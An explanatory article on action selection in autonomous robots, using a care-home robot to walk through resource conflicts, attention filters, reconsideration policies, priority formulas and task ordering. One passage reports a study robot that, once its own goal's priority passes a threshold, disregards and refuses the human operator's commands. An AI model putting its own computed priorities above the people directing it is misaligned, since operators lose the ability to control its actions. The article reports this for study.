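# How an autonomous robot chooses between competing tasks, and how to keep that choice safe around people

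## What it means for a robot to choose between activities

An autonomous robot works without a person steering each movement. When it has several jobs but only one body, its software must decide what the body does next, and decide again whenever circumstances change. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence call this problem action selection. It has become more pressing as robots have become more capable. Manufacturers now sell robots with ready-made software for walking, speaking and perceiving. In *TypeGo*, a design for the software that runs a four-legged robot, Chen, Schott and Zhong (2026) argue that the hard problem has moved from how a body moves to how the system decides.

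### One robot, five demands

Suppose a care home has one wheeled robot, with a single arm and gripper, a camera on its head and a loudspeaker. It is accompanying a resident to her physiotherapy appointment when a nurse asks it to bring a glass of water so another resident can take a medicine. The camera shows a walking stick on the corridor floor, where someone could trip over it. The robot's battery is running low. A fall alarm may also come from another room at any moment, so the robot must always be able to respond to one.

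Robots have done parts of this job for more than twenty years. *Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2003) describes tests of a robot called Pearl in a retirement community near Pittsburgh. Pearl reminded elderly residents of appointments and walked with them to the right room, in one case the physiotherapy department. Six residents took part in 12 scenarios over two days. Pearl delivered every reminder without outside help and completed every walk except one, when the resident said she needed no assistance and Pearl returned to its base. An earlier version that moved at a fixed speed had frustrated almost everyone, so the team made Pearl match each person's pace, which for many elderly people can be as slow as 5 centimetres a second. At that speed, a thirty-metre walk takes ten minutes, during which a nurse may need the robot for another task.

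But Pearl dealt with only one resident and one appointment at a time. Its reminder software modelled a single person's day, and Pineau and colleagues note that a nursing home would need a parallel plan for each resident. The trials are good evidence that a robot can escort a resident, but they provide very little evidence about what it should do when a second demand arrives halfway. Newer pilots add other duties. *Miroki at Annie Girardot Nursing Home*, an account by the robot's maker, Enchanted Tools, describes a trial of several weeks in which a social robot gave hydration reminders and did wellbeing checks alongside the caregivers' daily work.

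### Goals, activities and the terms for choosing

A goal is a state of the world that the robot should bring about or maintain, such as the resident being at her appointment or the battery staying above a safe level. An activity is a stretch of behaviour that serves one goal, such as escorting the resident or driving to the charger. Several activities can serve the same goal, and the robot may hold a goal for hours without acting on it.

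Arbitration means choosing one activity among several that compete for the same body, sensors or time. Towle and Nicolescu, in *An Auction Behavior-Based Robotic Architecture for Service Robotics*, also call it winner-take-all, and contrast it with command fusion, which combines the outputs of several behaviours into a single command. The robot uses command fusion when it curves around the walking stick while still heading down the corridor. This works for steering because a compromise between two directions is often a usable direction, but a compromise between going to the kitchen and going to the physiotherapy room would take the robot to neither.

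Priority is the rank or score that decides which activity goes first, usually based on how much is at stake, how soon it matters and what resources it takes. Preemption means stopping an activity before it is finished so that another can start. Computers preempt programs thousands of times a second without anyone noticing, but a robot that preempts an activity may leave a frail woman standing in a corridor. Chen and colleagues compare a robot to a computer's operating system, and the first limit they give for the comparison is that interrupting a motor has physical consequences, some of them unsafe.

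### When two activities conflict

A robot needs to choose between two activities only if they conflict. They conflict if both need the same resource at the same time, or if one undoes what the other has achieved. Otherwise the robot can do both, and a designer who makes it choose leaves part of the machine idle.

*Single Robot Multitasking Through Dynamic Resource Allocation* (Becker, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on this observation. Most control software gives the entire robot to one task at a time. This system treats the robot as a set of resources, namely two grippers, a head and a movable base, and each action specifies which of these it needs and whether it can share them. Driving requires exclusive control of the base. Picking up an object requires exclusive control of one gripper but only shared use of the head and the base, because the base only has to stay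 still. The robot can therefore run two pick-ups at the same table simultaneously, but not a pick-up and a drive. Resources that are still needed stay reserved after an action ends, so a gripper holding a cup remains reserved until the robot puts the cup down.

The software then chooses the robot's actions greedily. Each possible action generates a request with a score. A drive scores *n*/*d*, where *n* is the number of free grippers and *d* is the distance to the destination. Picking up and putting down get a fixed score higher than any drive's. The software accepts the highest-scoring request it can satisfy, then goes down the list and adds every request compatible with those it has already accepted.

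Becker and colleagues tested this on a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, which had to carry four objects to four destinations in any order. The robot knew the map and the objects' positions beforehand. It finished the task in all four layouts. In one, it lifted two objects together and later put one object down with one hand while picking up another with its other hand. In a different layout it did nothing in parallel, although some of the steps would have allowed it. The score depends mainly on distance, and each part of the program uses information about only its own part of the task, so the robot missed more efficient options that a plan for the whole task could have found. Computing the best allocation is infeasible for arbitrary tasks, which makes the greedy rule a reasonable compromise. In a care home, a bigger concern is that the design assumes actions run to the end without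 interruption, and an interrupted action has to restart from the beginning.

Applied to the care-home robot, the same bookkeeping looks like this.

| Activity | Wheels | Arm | Camera | Loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort the resident | moving at her pace | free | on the resident | occasional |
| Bring the water | moving | holding the glass | finding the glass | free |
| Pick up the walking stick | standing still | gripping the stick | on the stick | free |
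| Recharge | parked at the charger | free | free | free |
| Answer a fall alarm | moving | free | looking for the person | talking to the person |
| Answer a question about lunch | free | free | free | in use |

Answering the question about lunch only takes a few seconds of the loudspeaker, so it doesn't interfere with the escort. The trip for water and the escort both need the wheels, but for different destinations, so the robot has to choose between them. Picking up the stick conflicts with the escort while the resident is walking. Pineau and colleagues mention that elderly people commonly stop to catch their breath on such walks. If she stops beside the stick, the base is standing still and the arm is free, so the conflict disappears, provided the camera can cover both her and the stick. Whether two tasks conflict therefore depends on the moment as well as on the tasks, and a fixed table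 drawn up at the factory cannot settle every case. Once the robot has the stick in its gripper, it also cannot take the glass until it has found somewhere to put the stick.

Chen and colleagues measured how much time a robot loses when tasks conflict. Their software, running on a Unitree Go2 quadruped, lets only one task at a time control the legs, puts sounds in a queue, and runs tasks that need no exclusive hardware in parallel. They interrupted the robot during a search for a ball, which took about 35 seconds. A question about how many places it had explored needed no movement and added 0.15 seconds. An instruction to stop, check what was on its left and then resume needed the legs. It added 1.42 seconds to the time the two tasks would have taken separately, including 1.2 seconds to regenerate the next steps after the pause. This is an early prototype with ten trials per task, so the exact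 figures will not carry over to other machines, but the pattern probably will. Nearly all the added time came from both tasks needing the legs, rather than from having a second task.

*RA-RT* (2026), a scheduler for robot skills, uses a simpler and stricter rule for what can run at once. It allows up to eight simultaneous perception requests because they only read the sensors, while each physical action takes an exclusive lock. This rule is easy to check, but taken literally, it would forbid the two separate pick-ups that the PR2 performed together.

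Locks don't stop activities from undoing each other. Towle and Nicolescu give the case of one task that requires the robot to pick up an object and another that requires it to empty its gripper. If the tasks took turns with the gripper, they would satisfy the lock but accomplish nothing. Towle and Nicolescu call this loss of progress goal degradation, and they use it to explain why factory scheduling methods transfer badly to robots. A job waiting in a factory queue loses only time, because work on other jobs doesn't undo it, whereas a robot driving towards one goal may be driving away from another. If the robot keeps switching between the two, the result is what they call goal oscillation. In the care home, the robot would lead a resident up and down the same corridor while the water stayed in the kitchen.

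Time is also a resource, but no lock protects it. The appointment and the medicine each have a set time, so doing either the escort or the water first may mean failing at the other, even though the arm and the wheels are available for both. If the appointment and the medicine could both wait, the robot could do one task after the other without harm.

### Three time scales

Some of a robot's decisions are not choices between activities. If the resident stumbles into its path, the robot must stop its wheels within a fraction of a second, without first comparing physiotherapy with medicine. The robot can take a second or two to decide whether to break off the escort for a fall alarm. It can take longer to plan the order of the afternoon's errands, including routes and a charging stop, provided it keeps behaving sensibly in the meantime.

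Li Chen (2026), in *Rethinking AI Hardware*, allots microseconds to milliseconds for reflexes, milliseconds to seconds for scheduling tasks, and seconds to minutes for long-range planning. Separating these layers is meant to prevent a slow plan from delaying a reflex. Chen tested the scheme only in a simulation of 2,000 synthetic tasks and chose each layer's delay in advance, so the numbers illustrate the idea but do not confirm it on a machine. On the quadruped, a physical robot, the reflex layer checks its conditions 100 times a second, and the scheduler, which chooses between tasks, runs once every two seconds. When a person suddenly appeared in front of the robot, the reflex interrupted the ball search for a single avoiding movement, then immediately returned control. The interruption added 0.05 seconds beyond the movement itself.

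Roboticists learned to separate these speeds after earlier designs failed. Until the mid-1980s, robots were usually designed to sense the world, compute a plan and then carry it out. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, explains that the world could change while the planner was still computing, and that one step with an unexpected outcome left the robot executing the remaining steps in the wrong situation. He calls the visible symptom "running researcher syndrome", because someone had to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop. Several groups arrived more or less independently at a remedy with three parts: a fast controller tied to the sensors, a sequencer that selects which behaviour the controller runs, and a deliberator for slow computation. The robot may change behaviour several times before the deliberator returns an answer. In *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent,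 Reactive Agents*, also from the 1990s, Bonasso, Firby and colleagues insist that all three parts run concurrently without waiting for each other, and regard this as the key to making planning useful in a robot at all.

The middle layer of this arrangement mostly makes the choice between activities. Stanford University's *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a set of course notes, places priority-setting in the layer between the planner and the behaviours. The planner supplies options and forecasts, and reflexes can briefly override the choice.

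### Where the problem comes from

The argument for making a robot interruptible comes from work on people. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) assumed that the human nervous system works serially, doing only a few things at any instant, and asked how such a system could serve many needs. He reasoned that a queue is enough in a mild environment, where the needs together take up little of the available time and each is felt well before it becomes critical. In a harsher environment some goals have deadlines, so the system needs an interrupt mechanism, in which a process keeps checking for urgent conditions while other work goes on and can set that work aside, either abandoning it or resuming it later. Simon listed three sources of urgency: sudden events in the surroundings, bodily stores close to exhaustion, and alarming associations from memory. The fall alarm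 and the battery fit the first two closely. He also warned that organised behaviour stops when new interruptions keep breaking into the response to earlier ones. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) later built on his account, stressing that people have many independent motives and no single top-level goal from which the rest follow.

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) lists multiple goals first among the requirements for an autonomous robot, and notes that their relative importance depends on context. Brooks gives the example of a robot inspecting railway track. When it hears a train, getting off the track matters far more than inspecting the last ten ties, but it must still keep its balance as it moves. Brooks proposed layers that pursue their own goals at the same time, with higher layers able to override lower ones,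 so that the robot need not commit early to one goal. The robot he actually built wandered around laboratories and machine rooms. According to Gat, the approach was a dramatic early success at moving around without collisions, but there is no record of a flawless run by its most ambitious product, a robot called Herbert that fetched soda cans.

### The order of the designer's work

Anyone who designs or assesses the care-home robot encounters both Simon's watching process and Brooks's shifting priorities. The designer starts with a filter that determines whether the walking stick or the nurse's request gets any consideration while the robot is busy. The designer then ranks the demands that pass and chooses a mechanism to pick one of them. Next, the designer works out how the robot leaves the resident, if it must, and how it returns to the task. Since the nurse, the resident and the person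 waiting for water may all want different things, the designer also has to decide between people. A guard then limits what the robot may do near any of them, whatever activity it has picked. Finally, a test has to show that the robot chooses correctly when several of these demands arrive together.

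## Deciding which demands reach the robot's attention

Weighing a demand properly takes time and computing. Before leaving the resident to fetch the nurse's glass of water, the care-home robot would have to estimate how long the trip takes, whether the resident can safely wait, how late the medicine may be and whether the battery will last. Meanwhile the resident keeps walking and other people keep asking for things. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) note in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that long deliberation has the same weakness as the early planning robots, because the world may change before the deliberation ends. A robot that weighed every demand in full would neglect its current task and often reach its conclusions too late to use them.

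Designers therefore put a quick test before full deliberation. The test will sometimes be wrong. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* explains that better engineering cannot eliminate these errors, because a quick test that always predicted the result of full deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. Designers can only choose which kind of error the robot makes more often.

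### Insistence and the attention filter

Beaudoin and Sloman describe such a test. First, an event such as a battery sensor reading 25% or a microphone picking up a request generates a motive. A quick rule then gives the motive an insistence value, a rough estimate of its importance and urgency. The attention filter compares that value with a threshold, which rises and falls with what the robot is doing. The robot assesses the motive only if its insistence value exceeds the threshold. It then works out more carefully how much the goal matters, how soon it must be met, and what achieving it would take.

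Insistence determines only whether the robot considers a demand. The robot can still reject a very insistent demand after assessing it, and the demand may then keep interrupting. For example, a resident might press her call button every twenty seconds to have the television turned up. Beaudoin and Sloman's design therefore records which demands it has already processed, though it can reopen a rejected one if the situation changes.

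The test case is a robot nursemaid, a stationary machine that looks after a nursery of small mobile robots called babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of charge, or injure each other when crowded. Simple robots called nannies watch and carry them, and report problems to the nursemaid. Each report has an intensity, which serves as its insistence. The rules for setting intensity use only one or two readings. Intensity rises as a baby gets closer to a ditch. For a missing baby, it depends on the baby's age and how long ago the nursemaid last had news of it. A report of a dead robot has a fixed, high intensity.

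In one worked scenario, the nursemaid notices at time 12 that an area is overcrowded (intensity 3). At time 14, a nanny reports a baby with a low battery (intensity 4). The nursemaid orders a nanny to move one baby out of the crowded area, then turns to the battery problem. At time 16, it is still considering that problem when it infers that an older baby is missing (intensity 5), which interrupts it. The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area, schedules a search in case the baby doesn't turn up, and returns to the battery problem. While arranging the recharge, it pays no attention to a second baby whose charge is also low.

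The second baby illustrates the drawback of filtering, but the scenario can't show how often that drawback would be serious, because Beaudoin and Sloman wrote it by hand to explain a program Beaudoin was still building.

### Setting the threshold in the care home

The same scheme fits the care-home robot. The values here are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Demand | Insistence | Parked at the charger (threshold 1) | Walking her along a clear corridor (threshold 4) | Guiding her through a narrow doorway (threshold 7) |
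|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor wants a newspaper | 2 | assess | hold back | hold back |
| Battery at 25% | 3 | assess | hold back | hold back |
| Walking stick on the floor | 5 | assess | assess | hold back |
| Nurse wants water for a medicine | 6 | assess | assess | hold back |
| Fall alarm | 9 | assess | assess | assess |

Suppose the designer sets the corridor threshold at 9.5 to reduce interruptions. The robot then finishes every escort on time but ignores a person lying on the floor two rooms away. A sensible threshold can lead to the same failure if the insistence rule is poor. For example, a microphone may register a faint cry for help as ordinary speech, and a rule based on loudness would give it an insistence of only 3.

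A threshold of 1 in the corridor produces the opposite error. If five trivial requests arrive each minute and the robot stops for four seconds to weigh each one, it loses a third of its time, and a ten-minute walk takes fifteen. A robot that can plan while walking doesn't have to stop, but its planner is then busy weighing trivial requests when it should be finding a way round a blocked corridor.

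Holding a demand back is safer if the demand returns. The insistence of the battery demand rises as the charge falls, so at 10% it will pass a threshold that stopped it at 25%. The nursemaid's missing-baby signal also grows with time. If an alarm sounds only once, the software has to store it until the robot has assessed it.

Beaudoin and Sloman make the threshold depend on the urgency and importance of the goal the machine is planning for. A robot that works beside people should also raise it when an interruption could cause harm. Guiding a frail woman through a doorway may be no more important than walking her down the corridor, but a pause halfway through could unbalance her. The threshold should rise for those few seconds and then drop. If it stays high for the whole escort, the nurse's request waits ten minutes unnecessarily.

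Some signals should bypass the comparison. In Beaudoin and Sloman's nursemaid example, finding a baby at the very edge of a ditch can interrupt the nursemaid's planning at once. They still let the required intensity vary with the current goal, and they accept that such a quick filter will make mistakes. In a care home, it would be more prudent to let a fall alarm through whatever the threshold. The robot would then always assess the alarm, but might still decide to call a nurse and stay with the resident. The safety layer stops the robot for a person in its path without any assessment. The list of bypass signals has to stay short because each one, even when false, can interrupt the robot at a delicate moment.

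Experiments on people suggest how the bypass should work. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report a test in which people remotely steered a ground robot to identify a target. At the critical moment the experimenters triggered a battery failure, which made the robot head back to base by itself. Three parts of the screen showed this. Nine of 13 participants, absorbed in the camera picture, missed all three and kept trying to steer against the robot. In a second experiment the software replaced the camera picture with a message about the battery for four seconds. Nine of 11 participants gave up control immediately. The other two understood the message but thought they had time to finish.

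The groups were small, and a robot's planner differs from a human operator, but both can miss a warning that appears somewhere they don't check while busy. A bypass signal should suspend the planner's current work rather than wait in a queue until that work is finished. The results are also evidence against relying on a nurse with a tablet to catch what the robot's own filter misses.

### Using the current plan as a filter

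A threshold does not test whether a demand conflicts with the robot's current plans. In Bratman and colleagues' design, a compatibility filter checks each new option against the plans the agent has already adopted and drops those that conflict. The walking stick task passes this filter whenever the resident rests beside the stick, however minor the task is, but the trip for water does not.

The more detailed the plan, the more demands the filter drops. If the plan is only to have the resident at physiotherapy by ten, a detour past the nurses' station may fit, but not if the plan also fixes the corridor and the speed. Bratman and colleagues recommend leaving plans partly unspecified because details settled far in advance often turn out to be useless.

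The check must take much less computation than deliberation, for example by looking only at whether two activities overlap in time and place. A rough check may be "leaky", letting through options that clash, or "clogged", blocking options that would have fitted.

With this filter alone, the robot would finish every escort regardless of what happened elsewhere. A second mechanism, the filter override, therefore runs alongside it and lists conditions under which the robot considers a conflicting option anyway. A fall alarm would be one such condition. When the override is triggered, the robot weighs the new option against the conflicting part of its plan, and may well keep the plan.

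Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible results with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot sent to fix a computer display. Rosie expects a burnt-out picture tube and brings a new one.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Did that pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the small gain costs more time than it is worth |
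| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changes nothing |
| A spare tube is there, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing them is easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would displace important work | Carries on | Yes |

They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it carries on. In the last row, Rosie does something worse than a known alternative, but they do not count this as a fault because finding that out would not have been worth the effort. They also show that reducing either of the two errors increases the other. If the override fires less often, Rosie ends up in the second and third rows less often and in the fifth more often.

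They left open what should make the override fire. Cariani's proposal is to compare the new option with the current one on single features that the robot knows at almost no cost, and to reconsider if any one of them is much better:

*d*ᵢ(new) − *d*ᵢ(current) > τᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the score on feature *i*, and τᵢ is the margin required for that feature. For the care-home robot, the features might be risk of injury, closeness to a deadline and distance. The rule is easy to compute and inspect, but a demand that is moderately better on every feature and far better on none never triggers it. Cariani has not tested the rule in simulation and calls for others to do so.

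### How often to reconsider

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing such settings. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to earn points, while holes appear at random. The grid stands in for an office in which a robot delivers messages. Their override looks only at points, and fires when a new hole is worth more than the current target by some margin *v*. One version of their full deliberation also counts travel:

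value of a hole = points ÷ (distance to the hole + 2 × the distances from the hole to the tiles it needs)

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 6 points that is four steps away, and the one tile it needs is one step beyond the hole. The hole's value is 6 ÷ (4 + 2) = 1. A hole worth 9 points then appears 20 steps away, with a tile five steps from it. If *v* is 2, the override fires. The agent spends some time deliberating, values the new hole at 9 ÷ (20 + 10) = 0.3, and correctly stays on course for the first hole.

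*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld, with worlds that changed at different rates, to compare agents that reconsidered their goals at set points instead of relying on an override. The cautious agent reconsidered at every time step, an intermediate one did so after a fixed number of steps, and the bold one waited until it had completed its current goal. The bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds because it didn't waste time reconsidering its goal. The cautious agent did best in worlds that changed very fast.

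In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, using a filter with an override. The experiment tested every combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 ticks each. More committed agents tended to score higher, though the advantage was not enormous. In the slowest world, the scores of the most and least committed agents were statistically indistinguishable. The gap widened as the world sped up, then narrowed until the scores were again indistinguishable at the fastest rate.

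Pollack attributes the shape to two opposing effects. In a faster world, more options arrive and the agent has less time to weigh them, so filtering saves more time. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so filtering out a good option does more harm. In the slowest world neither effect matters much, because the agent has time for everything.

The two studies had different results in very fast worlds, where Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent beat the committed one and Pollack's never did. They used different filters, which may explain the difference. Both of Pollack's agents also failed at nearly everything in the fastest world, so there was little room for one to outperform the other. Both studies support making the robot's threshold depend on how busy the building is, since a setting that works at three in the morning will probably be wrong at lunchtime. Their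 results can't guide how the robot handles alarms, because an agent that missed a hole lost only a few points, while missing a person's fall could be fatal.

Kinny and Georgeff's agents kept the policy their designers gave them. Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose at each step whether to deliberate. It estimates how much better its next action would be if it deliberated first, subtracts what it would lose by taking the time, and deliberates only if the result is positive. In Tileworld this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies. It started with accurate information about how Tileworld changes, and the pattern never shifted, an advantage that a care-home robot would lack.

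Bratman and colleagues suggest a simpler form of self-adjustment, in which an agent raises its thresholds if it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation and lowers them if it misses too many opportunities. A real robot can log every wasted deliberation, but it learns of a missed demand only if someone reports it. If it relied only on its own logs, it would tend to become steadily harder to interrupt, so the adjustment also needs to use staff reports of ignored requests.

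### Attention as a checking rate

Both kinds of filter either admit a demand or block it. A design from psychology instead varies how often the robot checks for demands. Norman and Shallice proposed that people control action through two mechanisms. In contention scheduling, which handles routine actions, compatible actions run together, while conflicting ones compete and the most active wins. A supervisory attentional system intervenes when a situation is new or the routine competition reaches an impasse. It raises or lowers the activation of the competing actions, but the competition still selects which one runs.

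Caccavale, in *Flexible Task Execution and Cognitive Control in Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Alberto Finzi, turns this into robot software. Every behaviour has its own clock, which sets how long it waits before checking its sensors again. Two quantities control the clock. The first, λ, is the waiting time that the behaviour's own sensor readings call for. The second, μ, is the influence of the task, and starts at 1. Their ratio is the behaviour's emphasis:

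*e* = μ / λ

The behaviour checks its sensors again after 1/*e* seconds. In the thesis's simulations, λ runs from 0.01 to 1 second. Obstacle avoidance uses the longest wait when the nearest obstacle is a metre or more away, the shortest at half a metre or less, and a proportional wait in between. It checks about twice a second at 75 centimetres and a hundred times a second at 50 centimetres.

Emphasis also settles conflicts between behaviours. If two need exclusive use of the same resource, the one with the higher emphasis gets it. If they can share an output, the software averages their commands, weighted by emphasis, which is a form of command fusion. When the robot completes one step of a task, μ rises for the remaining steps. If μ doubles, those steps run twice as often and their commands get twice the weight. This favours a partly finished task over competing tasks, which is a mild form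 of hysteresis.

The care-home designer should calculate the risk of slow checking. The simulated robot drives at up to 0.4 metres a second, so if someone walks towards it at 1.2 metres a second, the gap can close by 1.6 metres in one second. A person just over a metre away could reach the robot before it next checks for obstacles. This kind of attention mechanism can decide between errands, but the safety layer needs a fast checking rate that no task can lower.

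Caccavale tested the system on errands that included no emergencies. In one simulated test, the robot was told to take something, but not which of several coloured objects to take. It could carry two at once. It delivered everything in all ten runs with two objects and all ten with three. It combined two pick-ups into one trip in six of the two-object runs and seven of the three-object runs. With two objects, the average time was 5.48 minutes, almost exactly what the two fetches took when the instruction named each object. But the time depended on whether the robot combined the pick-ups. The six combined runs averaged about 4.4 minutes and the other four about 7.1. A planner that looked ahead would presumably have combined the trips every time.

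In another simulated test, the robot had to carry out two plans of four actions each at the same time, and only attention determined the order. An action counted as best if it respected the plan's sequence and kept the total path short. Over ten runs, the robot chose the best action an average of 7.5 times out of 8. It made five poor choices and missed one opportunity in total.

In a third test, ten graduate students each made tea or coffee three times with the system's help. The system had to infer which drink the person was making from the objects they picked up, and it only announced its own actions, without moving anything. It helped correctly in 57% of the trials, and in another 27% the person had to correct it first. The remaining 17% failed. People did about 1.5 of the four actions themselves when the system guessed right, and 2.25 when they had to correct it.

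## Working out which task matters most

Once a demand has passed the filter, the robot needs a better measure than insistence to decide what to do next. Beaudoin and Sloman propose assessing a goal on importance, urgency, cost and opportunity. The designer then has to combine these into a priority, and different ways of combining them can lead the same robot to choose different tasks.

### Importance, urgency, cost and opportunity

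Importance is how much the robot gains by achieving a goal, or loses by failing to achieve it. Some goals, such as keeping a resident from injury, matter in themselves. Others matter only as a means to another goal, such as bringing a resident the glass of water she needs to swallow her medicine. If she already has a full jug beside her bed, bringing the glass hardly matters, although the medicine matters as much as before. The software therefore can't simply copy a task's importance from the goal it serves.

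Urgency describes how the value of a goal depends on when the robot achieves it. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish two forms. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to achieve the goal. At a quarter to five, for example, catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. Gradual urgency is how the result worsens with delay, as when a student loses five points for each day an essay is late. A physiotherapy appointment can have both, because every minute of lateness shortens the session and at some point the therapist moves on to the next patient.

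Urgency doesn't always rise steadily. Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of planting seeds, which has a right season. Similarly, some hours are better than others for mopping a corridor in a care home. They also describe goals where the chance of something going wrong grows with time. For example, the longer an unlocked bicycle stands outside, the more likely it is to be stolen.

The walking stick on the floor is one such case, and a designer can express the risk as a delay cost. Suppose one person passes the stick each minute, one passer-by in 500 trips over it, and the designer counts a fall as a loss of 1,000 points. The average delay cost is then 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 points a minute. All three inputs are guesses, but a nurse can check and correct each one.

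Cost covers whatever the robot uses up or gives up to achieve the goal, including battery charge, time, planning effort and other goals. An opportunity is a situation that lowers this cost. Picking up the stick may take two minutes if the robot has to drive to it, but only half a minute if the robot is already beside it.

The robot doesn't have to work out all four every time. Beaudoin and Sloman expect it to use rules of thumb when time or information is short, and recognising that one goal is extremely urgent may be enough.

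### A published formula

DIARC, a control architecture for robots that work with people, reduces these considerations to one number. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, define it in three steps:

importance = expected benefit − expected remaining cost − cost already spent

urgency = *u*min + (*u*max − *u*min) × (time since the goal began ÷ time allowed)

priority = importance × urgency

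Urgency rises linearly from *u*min to *u*max, two values between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Urgency has no value once the deadline has passed. Opportunity raises importance by lowering the expected remaining cost, rather than through a term of its own.

Schermerhorn and Scheutz published the settings for a simulated planetary survey, part of an experiment on robots that override orders. A person measured rocks, and the robot had to transmit the results within four minutes. The robot had three goals, each with an expected benefit of 1,800.

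| Goal | Cost | Urgency | Time allowed | Priority after *t* seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey commands | 600 | 0.5 throughout | 300 s | 600 |
| Find and keep a good transmission spot | 400 | 0 to 0.54 | 240 s | 3.15*t* |
| Transmit the data | 200 | 0 to 0.46 | 240 s | 3.07*t* |

The priority of obeying commands stays at (1,800 − 600) × 0.5 = 600. The priority of transmitting is 1,600 × 0.46 × *t*/240, which reaches 600 at about 195 seconds, the same figure as in the paper's text. From then on, the robot starts the transmission even if the person has given it other instructions.

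The published settings for finding a spot don't match the text. The settings give 1,400 × 0.54 × *t*/240, which reaches 600 at about 190 seconds. According to the text, the change happens at 150 seconds, and the robot may refuse commands during the last 90 seconds. Either one of the printed settings is wrong or the robot used different ones. An assessor would need to find out which, because the robot has 90 seconds to find a spot according to the text but only about 50 according to the settings.

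The robot's behaviour depends on which actions conflict as well as on the scores. Finding a spot stays slightly ahead of transmitting until the end, at 756 against 736. The robot can still transmit, because a higher-priority goal blocks only conflicting actions, and it can ask the person for the data while it drives.

The formula has two weaknesses in a care home. The first is that it measures urgency by the share of the allowed time that has passed, not by the time left. Suppose two tasks are due in ten minutes. The robot received one ten minutes ago, so half its time has passed and its urgency is halfway up the scale. A nurse has only just requested the other, so its urgency is at the minimum. The second weakness is that if the minimum is 0, the nurse's request starts with a priority of 0, however important it is.

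The formula also ignores how long a task takes. A 20-minute escort due in 22 minutes has two minutes to spare, while a five-minute errand with the same deadline has 17. In the planetary survey, a transmission took 15 seconds, so the robot could not finish one in time if it started after 225 seconds, yet the task's urgency kept rising until the final second. A better measure is slack, the time left before the deadline minus the time the task still needs. When slack falls below zero, the robot should stop hurrying and tell someone that the task will be late.

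### Cost already spent

Another problem is that the last term in the importance formula subtracts what the robot has already spent on a task, which can make it abandon a task that is nearly finished. Suppose a task has a benefit of 100, and the robot has spent 90 on it and needs to spend only 10 more. Its importance is 100 − 10 − 90 = 0. A new task with a benefit of 30 and a cost of 10 scores 20, so at equal urgency the robot would switch to it. But from this point on, finishing the old task would gain 90, while the new task would gain only 20. The 90 already spent is gone whichever task the robot chooses, so it should not affect the choice.

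The term does guard against endless retrying. In *The Utility of Affect in the Selection of Actions and Goals*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz describe a robot that asks people for directions. A useful answer is worth 100, each attempt costs 5, and half of all attempts should succeed, so one attempt has an expected gain of 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. If the robot considers only future costs and benefits and never revises its estimate of one half, the expected gain is still 45 after fifty failures. They show that such a calculation can recommend only never trying or trying until it works. Subtracting past costs would eventually stop the robot, but it would also stop a robot that was one step from success.

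Their remedy is to let failures lower the estimate of success. The robot judges each new attempt by its benefit and its own cost:

expected gain = (1 + *P*² − *N*²) × benefit − cost of the next attempt

*P* tracks recent successes and *N* tracks recent failures. Both start at 0, can rise towards 1, and fade with time. With a learning rate of 0.25, each failure closes a quarter of the gap between *N* and 1. Without fading, the expected gain falls from 95 to about 89 after one failure, 76 after two and 37 after five. It drops below zero at about the point where the accumulated costs would exceed the benefit.

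The robot can also switch options partway through. When it had a second option worth 150 that cost 15 per attempt, it chose that one first and switched to the lower-cost one by the tenth attempt. The result depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.025 the robot kept asking for the foreseeable future, and at 0.5 it gave up too early. Schermerhorn and Scheutz calculated these results for an example, so the results show how the mechanism works but don't provide settings for a real robot. Their planetary experiment doesn't provide them either, because it held benefits and costs constant and so never tested the term for past costs.

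### Why the most important task should not always go first

Even a good importance score can put tasks in a bad order, because a long task delays every task after it. Suppose the resident is still in her chair and the robot has three tasks to do. Each has a delay penalty, the number of points lost for every minute until the robot finishes it.

| Task | Duration (minutes) | Delay cost (points per minute) | Delay cost ÷ duration |
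|---|---|---|---|
| Escort the resident | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Bring the water | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Pick up the walking stick | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

If the robot does the tasks in order of penalty per minute of delay, highest first, it finishes the escort at minute 20, the water at minute 25 and the stick at minute 27. The total penalty is 20 × 10 + 25 × 6 + 27 × 2 = 404 points. If it brings the water, then picks up the stick, then escorts the resident, the total is 5 × 6 + 7 × 2 + 27 × 10 = 314 points. The escort finishes seven minutes later, but the other two tasks each finish 20 minutes earlier.

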